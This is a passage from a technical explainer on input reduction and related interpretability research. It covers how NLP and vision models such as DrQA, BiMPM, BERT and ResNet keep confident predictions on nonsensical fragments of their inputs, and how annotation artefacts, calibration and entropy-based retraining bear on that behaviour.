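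One passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, a BERT model correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. Welbl and colleagues then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", and the model gave the same answer with a probability of 99%. They counted a replacement as successful only if the probability rose, which is a stricter test than the one used in input reduction.

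Welbl and colleagues trained the model on SQuAD2.0, an extension of SQuAD with over 43,000 unanswerable questions, so it had learned to reply that a passage contains no answer. Swapping names still succeeded on 54.7% of the questions it had answered, when the search could make up to six replacements and try 256 names at each step. Swapping other words for words of the same grammatical type succeeded on up to 95%. Some of the new questions were invalid because they were ungrammatical, made no sense or had the same answer as before. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they judged 84% of the name swaps valid but only 51% of the others. Multiplying 54.7% by 84% gives about 46%, a rough estimate of how often a valid name swap succeeded.

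RoBERTa was less vulnerable, at 34.5%. Attacks on BERT succeeded on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa failed, so the two models had largely the same weaknesses. BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and these rates may not hold for later models.

Training BERT on randomly altered questions, with "no answer" as the correct response, cut the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%. The model's overall F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, stayed at 76.5. But its score fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones.

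The same kind of training also raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's harder test set, which adds sentences designed to expose too much sensitivity. The two faults may share a cause here. A model that makes little use of the names in a question will not distinguish "Fort Caroline" from "Robert Oppenheimer", and a sentence about somebody else will easily mislead it.

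## What did the first experiments find?

Feng and colleagues trained one model for each of their three tasks, froze it, and ran input reduction on validation examples, which are labelled examples held back from training. All three models are older than BERT. DrQA, the SQuAD model, processes the question and the passage with recurrent networks. BiMPM (Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching), the SNLI model, matches the premise and the hypothesis in both directions. Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, the VQA model, combines the question with features of the picture.

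| Task | Model | Text reduced | Accuracy on full inputs | Average words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | DrQA | Question | 77.41% | 2.27 |
| SNLI | BiMPM | Hypothesis | 85.71% | 1.50 |
| VQA | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | Question | 61.61% | 2.30 |

### Short inputs, steady confidence

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, put the average SQuAD question at 11.54 words, so the typical question in the 2018 experiment lost about four fifths of its length. They also repeated the measurement and found short fragments with newer networks and on other datasets. On SQuAD, reduced questions averaged 2.04 words for their DrQA model, and 2.32 and 2.65 for the pretrained language models BERT and XLNet. On five other question-answering datasets, the averages for BERT and XLNet ranged from 1.05 to 2.55.

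The reduced questions averaged about two words, but their lengths varied widely. Longpre and colleagues found that 40% of the reduced questions on SQuAD were empty, meaning the model gave the same answer from the passage alone.

The models' confidence changed little overall in the 2018 experiments, falling slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rising on VQA. Feng and colleagues report that on about 80% of validation examples in each task, confidence never dropped more than 0.05 below its starting value during the reduction. A user who saw only the confidence would probably not have been able to tell a full question from a fragment.

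Only some of the fragments are nonsensical. Given the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", BiMPM labelled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction, and it kept that label when only "dancing" remained, though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. A person would surely say that "dancing" agrees with the premise. Input reduction cut another example, the question "Where was the Central Secretariat based?", to "the based", which means nothing.

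Other fragments are reasonable. One premise described a man with his mouth open adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrank to "sleeping", which still contradicts the premise. "The man is wearing a blue shirt" shrank to "blue" when the premise described a man in a black shirt. In VQA, "what is the man riding" became "man riding", and anyone looking at the picture could still answer "elephant".

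The VQA results also need a baseline, because the network can sometimes guess an answer from the picture alone. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) finds that the same VQA network keeps about 44.3% of its original accuracy when the questions are empty. Deleting every word except "color" from the questions raises this to more than 50%. The paper suggests that the network uses generic words such as "color", "many" and "how" to determine the type of answer, then picks an answer of that type to suit the image. That would explain fragments like "color", the only word left from "what color is the skiers backpack".

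*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applies input reduction to the model Pythia on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Pythia can answer "unanswerable", and it did so for 72% of the questions once about half the words were removed. DrQA could not do this because it always had to choose a span from the passage.

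### Could people answer the reduced questions?

To check whether the fragments were unreadable, Feng and colleagues randomly selected 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers tried to give the right answer from the full examples, and another group tried from the reduced ones. In a separate comparison, workers chose between a reduced input and a random fragment of the same length.

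| Task | Human score, full input | Human score, reduced input | Preferred the reduced input to a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |

The models would score 100% on both versions by construction, so the informative comparison is between the two groups of people. On SQuAD, VQA and entailment, the drop in accuracy between the groups is far too large to be sampling error.

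The drop on neutral pairs is only 2.74 points, which chance could easily produce with samples of this size. People scored 55.40% on the full neutral pairs, so their accuracy had less room to fall. They may also have answered "neutral" when a fragment gave too little information, since the label means that the hypothesis might be true. That would raise the neutral score and lower the entailment score, which did fall below the one third expected from blind guessing. The 60.60% score on contradictions is probably due to fragments such as "sleeping" and "blue", since a habit of answering "neutral" would not explain it.

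The accuracy study therefore supports the claim that many reduced inputs had lost information that people needed. It does not show that the fragments were meaningless to people, nor does it show whether the model needed the same information.

The score of 31.72 is also hard to interpret without a control showing how well people do on questions shortened at random. Longpre and colleagues included such a control in a study of 100 SQuAD examples. People scored an F1 of 91.2 on full questions, 41.6 on BERT's reduced questions, 37.6 on XLNet's and 26.5 on random fragments of matching length. Input reduction therefore kept words that were somewhat more useful to a reader than random words, though people still failed on most of the questions.

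One comparison in that study looks unreliable. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the fragments from BERT and XLNet are no easier to read than those from DrQA. They list the 2018 result of 31.7 as an exact-match score, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, and this is nearly the same as BERT's exact-match score of 32.0. But Feng and colleagues describe 31.7 as an F1 score, and BERT's fragments score about ten points higher on F1. The two crowds also differed, with people in the later study doing better on full questions too, so neither comparison ranks the models reliably.

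The preference study does include random fragments, but it doesn't ask anyone to answer a question. Most of its results are close to the 50% expected from people with no preference. VQA is an exception, where people favoured the reduced inputs, while on entailment they leaned towards the random ones. A result near 50% could mean that both fragments were useless or that both made some sense, and only the accuracy scores can help to distinguish these possibilities.

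### The question about the Broncos

The full reduction path for the question about the Broncos shows when the question stops being answerable, which averages don't show. The two confidences in each row are for the first and last words of the model's answer, "Stanford University".

| Word deleted | Question afterwards | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
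| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first word deleted was "Broncos", which made the question unanswerable because the passage also says where the Panthers practised. The gradient estimate had ranked "Broncos" below every other word, including "the" and "for", so a heatmap of the full question would have shown the team name in a pale colour. Feng and colleagues argue that any reasonable interpretation method should select that word.

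Their objection assumes that a good heatmap marks the words a careful reader would need. If the model ignored the team name, a heatmap that shaded "Broncos" lightly would be accurate, even though the model should have used the name. The reduction path alone can't show whether the model ignored it, because the model may have used the name in the full question and then happened to favour Stanford when the name was missing. Asking the same model where the Panthers practised would be a more direct test, because a model that ignored team names would answer "Stanford University" again.

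Feng and colleagues stress that the question became unanswerable long before it was short enough to be an outlier. The example's last step is less typical, because confidence fell to 0.40 and 0.50, while in 80% of cases it stayed within 0.05 of the original.

### When the heatmap shifts

Feng and colleagues found that the words left at the end overlapped little with the most important words in the original heatmap. They attribute this to how the scores change between deletions, and illustrate it with the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" In the accompanying passage, the company Death Wish Coffee wins a contest sponsored by QuickBooks and receives a free 30-second commercial.

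The program first deleted "contest" and then "QuickBooks", which was by then the least important word. Deleting "QuickBooks" barely changed the prediction, but it moved "advertisement" from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Feng and colleagues describe this as a gap between first-order and second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when the input changes, which is what a word's importance measures. Second-order sensitivity is how much the importance scores themselves change when the input changes. For two words xᵢ and xⱼ, the effect of deleting xᵢ on the importance of xⱼ is:

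g(xⱼ | x without xᵢ) − g(xⱼ | x)

Some invented confidences show how this can be large when xᵢ hardly matters by itself:

| Words in the question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Both "QuickBooks" and "advertisement" | 0.80 |
| Only "advertisement" | 0.79 |
| Only "QuickBooks" | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.78 |

Deleting "QuickBooks" lowers the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.79, so the word's importance is 0.01. Before the deletion, the importance of "advertisement" is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Afterward, it is 0.79 − 0.78 = 0.01. The heatmap score for "advertisement" therefore falls by 0.29, even though the confidence changes by only 0.01.

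The sentiment model from the worked example could not behave this way, because deleting a word with a weight near zero barely changes the importance of the others. If deleting an unimportant word causes a large shift, the network is combining words in a way that a sum of separate weights cannot reproduce. A heatmap gives each word one shade, so readers can easily picture such a sum, which Feng and colleagues warn can be misleading.

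Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had earlier produced similar shifts on purpose, altering images step by step to change the heatmap as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same. In the QuickBooks question, the shift came from ordinary deletions that were not meant to change the heatmap. This is only one example, though, and the 2018 paper does not measure how often a word moves so far in the ranking, or how much of the movement comes from estimating importance with gradients instead of deleting each word.

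### A second SNLI model and earlier checkpoints

A reduced input might only reflect a quirk of one trained network. To test this on SNLI, Feng and colleagues used BiMPM to produce reduced inputs, took fifty from each of the three classes, and gave them to the Decomposable Attention Model, which ignores word order, while BiMPM reads words in sequence. The second model gave the same label as BiMPM on 81.3% of the inputs, or about 122 of 150.

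Each class had the same number of examples, so a model that gave every short hypothesis the same label would have agreed on only a third of them. A single default answer therefore cannot explain the match. Shared training could explain it, since both models had learned from SNLI and may have picked up the same associations between words and labels. Feng and colleagues also point out a security risk, because there are few enough very short inputs for an attacker to try by brute force, and fragments that work on one model may work on another whose internals the attacker can't see.

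Two models can agree on a given fragment and still reduce the same question to different fragments. Longpre and colleagues compared reduced SQuAD questions from different architectures, measuring overlap as the number of words two fragments shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Fragments from DrQA and BERT overlapped by 32.1% on average, against 13.0% for random fragments, and were identical for 9.9% of questions. When two copies of a model differed only in the random seed used for training, the overlap was 57.1%, but only 33.6% of the fragments were identical.

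Feng and colleagues also checked whether the effect appears only at the end of training, when networks often become too confident. They ran input reduction on DrQA after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). Each time, the questions shrank to about the same length as with the finished model, and confidence stayed high. They concluded that high confidence late in training could not be the only cause, and that the model's confidence was also insensitive to drastic changes in the input.

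There is much less evidence from 2018 for classifiers that read a single text. Feng and colleagues give no average lengths, confidences or human scores for film reviews or Quizbowl. All their measurements come from tasks with a second input that stayed complete, whereas a classifier given a film review reduced to one word has nothing else to read.

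## Why do models keep their answers on unreadable fragments?

The predicted label stays the same even after input reduction removes almost every word, and the model's confidence usually remains high. These two results may need different explanations, because the basic procedure uses only the label to determine whether to continue deleting words.

Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Overconfidence: a fragment is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data, and ordinary training does not teach a model to be unsure about such inputs.
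- Annotation artefacts: the way people build a dataset can leave patterns that predict the label without the intended reasoning, and a fragment may preserve one of these patterns.
- Unrecognised signals: a fragment may contain real evidence for the answer that people do not notice or cannot use.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same fragment, but they lead to different predictions. If overconfidence is the cause, models whose confidence matches their accuracy more closely should be less sure of fragments. If artefacts are the cause, a fragment should lose its effect on a model trained on data that other people collected in another way. If the signals are real, fragments should keep their effect across datasets, and a model that learns to ignore them should do worse on new data.

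### Training a model to be unsure

Most classifiers learn by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network to give more probability to the correct labels of the training examples. A network that already classifies an example correctly can still improve its training score by raising the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, so long training favours extreme probabilities. Every SQuAD training example pairs a complete question with an answer, so the training objective doesn't specify what the probabilities should be when the question is "did".

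Feng and colleagues base their explanation on this gap. They think the model stayed confident without the word "Broncos" because its training had never rewarded it for being less confident when the input supports no answer.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the number so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. Feng and colleagues did not expect this to help, because it corrects confidence across those examples as a whole and not on particular inputs such as fragments. Dividing every score by the same positive number also leaves the highest score highest, so any fragment that kept the label before scaling will keep it afterwards.

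They changed the training objective instead, using entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the labels. With three labels and natural logarithms, a model that gives each label a probability of one third has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible value. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39.

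Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all their training examples. They then continued training the existing model to maximise:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on the ordinary examples x, and the second rewards uncertainty on the fragments x̃. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two batches of fragments.

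| Task | Model accuracy on full inputs | Average words left | Human score on the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | Entailment 27.66 → 32.37; neutral 52.66 → 50.50; contradiction 60.60 → 63.90 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 |

After the extra training, accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, and the SQuAD fragments more than doubled in length. Many of them also became readable. Before the training, reduction shortened "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" to "Who the defeat the", but afterwards it stopped at "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game".

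Longer fragments are easier to answer whatever words they contain, so the human scores alone don't show that the model now keeps better words. The comparison with random fragments of the same length is more informative. On SQuAD, the share of crowd workers who preferred the reduced question to a random one rose from 53.70% to 62.75%, which suggests that the model did get better at choosing words. On VQA, the share barely changed, from 61.60% to 61.88%, so the gain in human accuracy there may come from the extra words.

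As a control, Feng and colleagues trained the models in the same way on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths, and neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs improved. The simplest version of the overconfidence explanation, that models are confident on any short question, doesn't easily account for this, because training on random fragments should then have lowered their confidence. Perhaps confidence was already low on most random fragments, so the entropy term had little to correct. Input reduction searches for the exceptions. A 12-word question contains 12 one-word fragments and 66 two-word fragments, and the program needs only one that keeps the answer.

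### Confidence on damaged text in newer models

Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether models become less confident when their input is damaged. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested two diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer starting with the words they are most confident about. The models solved school mathematics problems before and after characters were swapped to create typing errors. The errors reduced the accuracy of one model, LLaDA 8B, from 0.560 to 0.373, but its average confidence only fell from 0.988 to 0.982.

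The model's confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yadav and colleagues found that the probability of a correct answer getting higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.666 to 0.575, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Temperature scaling brought average confidence much closer to accuracy but left this figure at 0.575, because it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

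However, a simple classifier that read LLaDA's internal states could tell clean from corrupted text almost perfectly. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model silently repairs a damaged problem into a coherent one and then solves that problem consistently, so its confidence reflects the repaired version. A model might similarly treat the reduced question "did" as the most likely question about the passage. Nobody has shown that DrQA did this, though, and DrQA, a recurrent network from 2017, is a very different system from LLaDA.

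Two conventional language models in the same study, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, kept more of the warning signal under noise. The comparison covers only four models, and confidence is defined differently for the two families, so it doesn't settle whether diffusion causes the difference.

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed whole classes of words from questions and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on what remained. The mildest filter dropped words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Stricter filters kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, to single digits in the worst cases. Most of the commercial models also wrote longer answers to the shortened questions.

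These models clearly depended on the missing words. But the filter removed words by grammatical class without checking whether the answer stayed the same, so the experiment resembles random shortening more than input reduction. Adeyemi and colleagues also measured accuracy, not confidence. A current model could fail on most questions with words removed and still keep its answer on a few carefully chosen fragments.

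### Clues left by the people who wrote the data

Researchers usually look for annotation artefacts with a partial-input test. They remove one part of every example, such as the premise in SNLI, train a new model on what is left, and test it on examples with the same part missing. If the new model does much better than always choosing the most common label, the remaining part contains clues to the label, even though that part should not be enough to determine it.

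Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It chose the right label for 67.0% of them, while always guessing the most common label would be right for 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, its accuracy was about 53%.

The clues come from shortcuts that crowd workers took. Many contradicted a caption by writing that someone was "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, or by using "nobody" or "no". "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. For statements that had to be true, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For statements that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption did not mention.

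Some of the 2018 fragments fit this explanation well. The hypothesis "a man is sleeping" was reduced to "sleeping", which is one of the strongest signs of contradiction in the dataset. But "sleeping" also makes sense as a contradiction of the premise, which is about a man adjusting dials, so we can't tell from the fragment alone whether the model compared it with the premise or only associated the word with the label.

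Sentence length is also a clue to the label, but it explains less. About half of hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments. A model that had learned this would lean towards entailment as a hypothesis got shorter, which could help it keep an entailment prediction but would make it less likely to keep a contradiction prediction. Yet contradictions could also be reduced to single words without changing the prediction.

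Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.00% on SNLI. On one dataset, which asks, for example, whether a participant in an event was aware of it, the model reached 86.57%. The best published result for a system that saw both sentences was 80.6%. On four other datasets, the model did no better than always guessing the most common label, so such clues are widespread but not universal.

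Newer data has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers also contain such clues. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share habits of their own. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words most strongly tied to contradiction in a hypothesis-only model were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

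### What a partial-input test can miss

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of each input does poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by hiding the label in SNLI examples with two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. When the premise contained code word A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Other premise code words changed what B, D and F stood for. A model that sees only one of the sentences can do no better than chance on the code, but a model that sees both can get every label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

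Real data contains weaker versions of this pattern. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses and then gave another one the last noun of the premise as well. Accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, so the extra noun solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. (With both sentences complete, BERT reached 88.28%.)

In one of those examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". A person would not call that a contradiction, but the training data paired captions about children smiling at cameras with hypotheses in which they cried. Input reduction on SNLI keeps the whole premise, so the model's prediction may similarly depend on the combination of a one-word hypothesis and a word in the premise. A hypothesis-only test would not reveal this.

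A successful test shows that clues exist, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on complete examples uses them. To look for evidence that models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The Decomposable Attention Model, the design to which the 2018 fragments later transferred, scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

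A model that followed only the clues used by the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard example wrong. The Decomposable Attention Model still got 69.4% of them right, so it must have been using the premise much of the time, or other clues that the simple classifier had missed.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a model given only part of the input had answered correctly, and edited the part it hadn't seen so that the right label changed. A model that ignored the edit would have repeated its old answer. Models trained on complete examples often changed their answers correctly, even when clues for the old label were strong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same caution to models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves one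 cue in the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

A model may give a fragment and the full sentence the same label for different reasons. A clue tied to the word "sleeping" may be the best evidence the model has when only that word is left, but it may also use other evidence when it has the full sentence.

### Do the fragments work on other datasets?

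Longpre and colleagues tested the explanations on question answering, starting with overconfidence. Earlier studies had found that large pretrained models such as BERT were better calibrated than older networks, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, even on text from unfamiliar sources. If poor calibration produced the fragments, these models should need more of the question to keep their answers. Yet input reduction still shortened SQuAD questions to between two and three words for BERT and XLNet, about the same as for DrQA. BERT was more confident in its answer on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases.

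The 85% figure is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than it appears, because the method tends to raise confidence. At each step the program removes the word whose absence leaves confidence highest, so confidence rises whenever a deletion can raise it. The sentiment model in the worked example also became more confident as words were removed, though nothing was wrong with it. The evidence from length is stronger, although a model can be well calibrated on whole questions from a new source and poorly calibrated on fragments of questions.

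Longpre and colleagues found a 57.1% overlap between the fragments from models that differed only in their random seed, compared with 13.8% for random fragments of the same length. Randomness in training therefore only partly determines which words remain.

Artefacts were harder to test because every dataset has its own. Longpre and colleagues reasoned that if a fragment depended on the quirks of one dataset, a model trained on another should be unable to answer it. Their six datasets drew questions from sources such as crowd workers, trivia fans and search-engine logs. They used a BERT model trained on one dataset to reduce 2,000 of its questions, then tested a BERT model trained on another dataset on the reduced questions.

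For each of the 30 pairings of two different datasets, they had three F1 scores: one on full questions, one on the fragments and one on random fragments of the same length. The share of the gap that the fragments closed is:

(F1 on fragments − F1 on random fragments) / (F1 on full questions − F1 on random fragments)

This share averaged 46.6%. The underlying scores averaged about 49.5 on full questions, 33.4 on fragments and 17.5 on random fragments. The same calculation on the XLNet results gives about 31%.

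The fragments also overlapped across datasets. When BERT models trained on the other five datasets reduced SQuAD questions, their fragments overlapped with the SQuAD model's by 35.0% on average, compared with 12.8% for random fragments. The overlap across seeds was higher, at 57.1%, so the training data may have some influence.

Finally, Longpre and colleagues trained BERT to have low confidence on fragments, much as Feng and colleagues had done, but from the start of its training on question answering. The fragments became longer, and people's F1 score on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7. The new models' average F1 across 12 datasets fell by 2.7 points when the questions came from a dataset they had not trained on. If the original fragments had reflected a harmful bias, it should have risen. F1 also fell by 0.2 on the dataset they had trained on, and by 0.6 on Jia and Liang's test set, where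 the passages contain added misleading sentences.

Results for individual models varied widely around the average. The model trained on SearchQA, a set of clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lost 5.9 points on other datasets, but the one trained on HotpotQA lost only 0.6, well within its margin of error. The SQuAD model gained 3.1 points on the passages with misleading sentences. Welbl and colleagues also saw an improvement on this kind of test after training BERT to reject altered questions.

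### The problem of the empty question

Longpre and colleagues found no evidence that poor calibration, lack of pretraining or dataset-specific bias explains why models keep their answers on these fragments. They suggest that the fragments may contain useful signals that carry over from one dataset to another, even if people can't interpret them.

The most common SQuAD fragment complicates this explanation because it is an empty question, which cannot carry any signal. If the model gives the same answer without a question, the answer must come from the passage, perhaps because one name or date looks like something people would ask about. This is a partial-input effect in the passage, which input reduction leaves unchanged.

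Such a habit could easily work on several datasets. In all six, every question had an answer that was a span of the passage. A model trained on any of them learns that it must pick something and that some spans are more likely to be right than others. Transfer between datasets is therefore evidence against a bias peculiar to one of them, but not against a bias they share.

The penalty may have a similar side effect. Rewarding uncertainty on a passage with no question, or with only "who", discourages the model from using how likely each span is to be an answer. That is legitimate evidence when a question is vague or unfamiliar. The 2.7-point loss could therefore come from suppressing useful signals in either the fragments or the passage.

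The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. According to Longpre and colleagues, 40% of the SQuAD fragments were empty. The matching random fragments would then have been empty too, so at least 40% of the pairs should have been identical, but the reported figure for BERT is 0.9%. The model would also have kept its original answers on those questions, which should have raised its F1 on random SQuAD fragments to around 35, but the reported score is 26.42. Longpre and colleagues may have left empty fragments out of these comparisons, but they don't explain how they scored them, so it is unclear how much of the 46.6% involves fragments that contain any words.

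The most common non-empty fragments were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". Some of these can be enough to answer the question. "When" indicates that the answer is a date, so a person could also answer if the passage mentions only one. Longpre and colleagues note that these words are also common in full questions, which makes it hard to measure how much information they contribute.

### Retraining on five per cent of an image

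If a fragment contains a real pattern, a new model should be able to learn the task from fragments alone. The text experiments didn't test this, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested it on images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird. They define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

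Their program replaced pixels with a neutral value one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's predicted class, until 5% of the original pixels remained. The original networks classified these nearly blank images as accurately as full ones, with slightly higher confidence on average. Four people who tried the same task got 19.2% right, about twice the 10% expected from guessing.

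Carter and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on the 5% versions of the training images. A ResNet20 network scored 92.49% on the 5% versions of the test images, against 92.52% when trained and tested on full images. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random instead, it scored 50.25%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network trained on 10% of each image reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% with full images.

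They concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, and that poor calibration alone could not explain the networks' confidence. As a separate check, they recalibrated the networks with temperature scaling. The sets of pixels needed for 99% confidence grew slightly but still made no sense to people.

A second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that any network would recognise these patterns. One ResNet18 network classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy. Another ResNet18 with a different random starting point scored only 25.8% on the same images, and networks of two other designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%. In text, by comparison, a second SNLI model agreed with the first on about four fifths of its fragments.

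Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the data contains many patterns and that each network settles on different ones. The retraining results allow another reading. In this table, each row is the network that chose the pixels, and each column is the network design then trained on them.

| Source of the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
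| Chosen by ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| Chosen by VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| Full images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

ResNet18 is the most accurate of the three designs on full images. On images reduced to 5% of their pixels, accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels, and the new network's design makes little difference. ResNet20 is even more accurate on the 5% chosen by ResNet18 than on full images.

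This is probably because the choice of pixels reveals the first network's answer. The program kept whichever pixels supported the predicted class, so their positions and colours may encode that class. A new network can learn this code without learning anything about airplanes or birds. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class to avoid revealing the true one, but the prediction was right more than 90% of the time, so revealing the prediction helps the new network nearly as much.

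The new networks also did badly on complete images. After training on the 5% versions, ResNet20 got only 21.02% right. Carter and colleagues point out that these networks had never trained on anything like a full image, so the result doesn't prove that they had learned a code, though we would expect it if they had.

No network chose the random pixels, so the choice of pixels cannot reveal the answer. The 50.25% accuracy on them is therefore cleaner evidence that scattered pixels contain information people can't easily use, though it supports a weaker claim than 92.49% would.

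The image study also differs from the text work on whether small subsets are harmful. Misclassified images needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence than correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about them overall. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing made the sufficient subsets larger. It also lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary images from 92.52% to 91.02% but raised it from 69.44% to 75.46% on images with added blur, noise and other damage. Longpre and colleagues found that discouraging small fragments mostly lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their method differs from random hiding, which does not single out the fragments on which a model is most confident.

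A text version of the retraining test would reduce every training example and train a new classifier on the fragments. It would have the same weakness, because input reduction also selects words according to the predicted label. Shortening texts by a rule that ignores the label would avoid this. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language datasets, describes roughly similar experiments in reading comprehension, where models trained on text with masked, missing or shuffled words scored nearly as well as models trained on intact text. Those datasets must contain a good deal of evidence that survives these changes. The results don't show whether a model trained on intact text relies on that evidence, because retraining may teach the new model to use evidence that the original model ignored.

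## Is the reduced input minimal, and is it the only one?

People sometimes describe a reduced input as the minimum a model needs for its prediction. That could mean any of three things:

- The reduced input is 1-minimal if deleting any single word from it changes the prediction.
- It is subset-minimal if no smaller selection of its words gives the same prediction, however many words are deleted at once.
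- It is the smallest possible if no sufficient subset of the original text has fewer words.

A smallest possible fragment is always subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal fragment is always 1-minimal, but the reverse is not always true in either case. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal explanations from the smallest possible ones, which it calls "cardinally-minimal". It uses a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the explanation guarantees the prediction.

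The stronger claims take more work to check. This table counts the model runs needed to test every smaller set that could disprove each claim:

| Claim | 2 words left from 12 | 8 words left from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-minimal | 2 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | 3 | 255 |
| Smallest possible | 13 | More than 2 trillion |

Most of the 2018 fragments were very short, so checking whether they were subset-minimal would have taken little compute. A two-word fragment needs only one extra run, on an empty text.

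### When the loop stops too soon

Input reduction is a greedy search that deletes the word that looks least important at each step and never restores it. With two labels and exact importance scores, the result is always 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any one of the remaining words would change the prediction. The least important word is the one whose deletion leaves the highest confidence in the original label, and with two labels the prediction changes when that confidence falls below 0.5. If deleting the least important word takes the confidence below 0.5, deleting any other single word must too.

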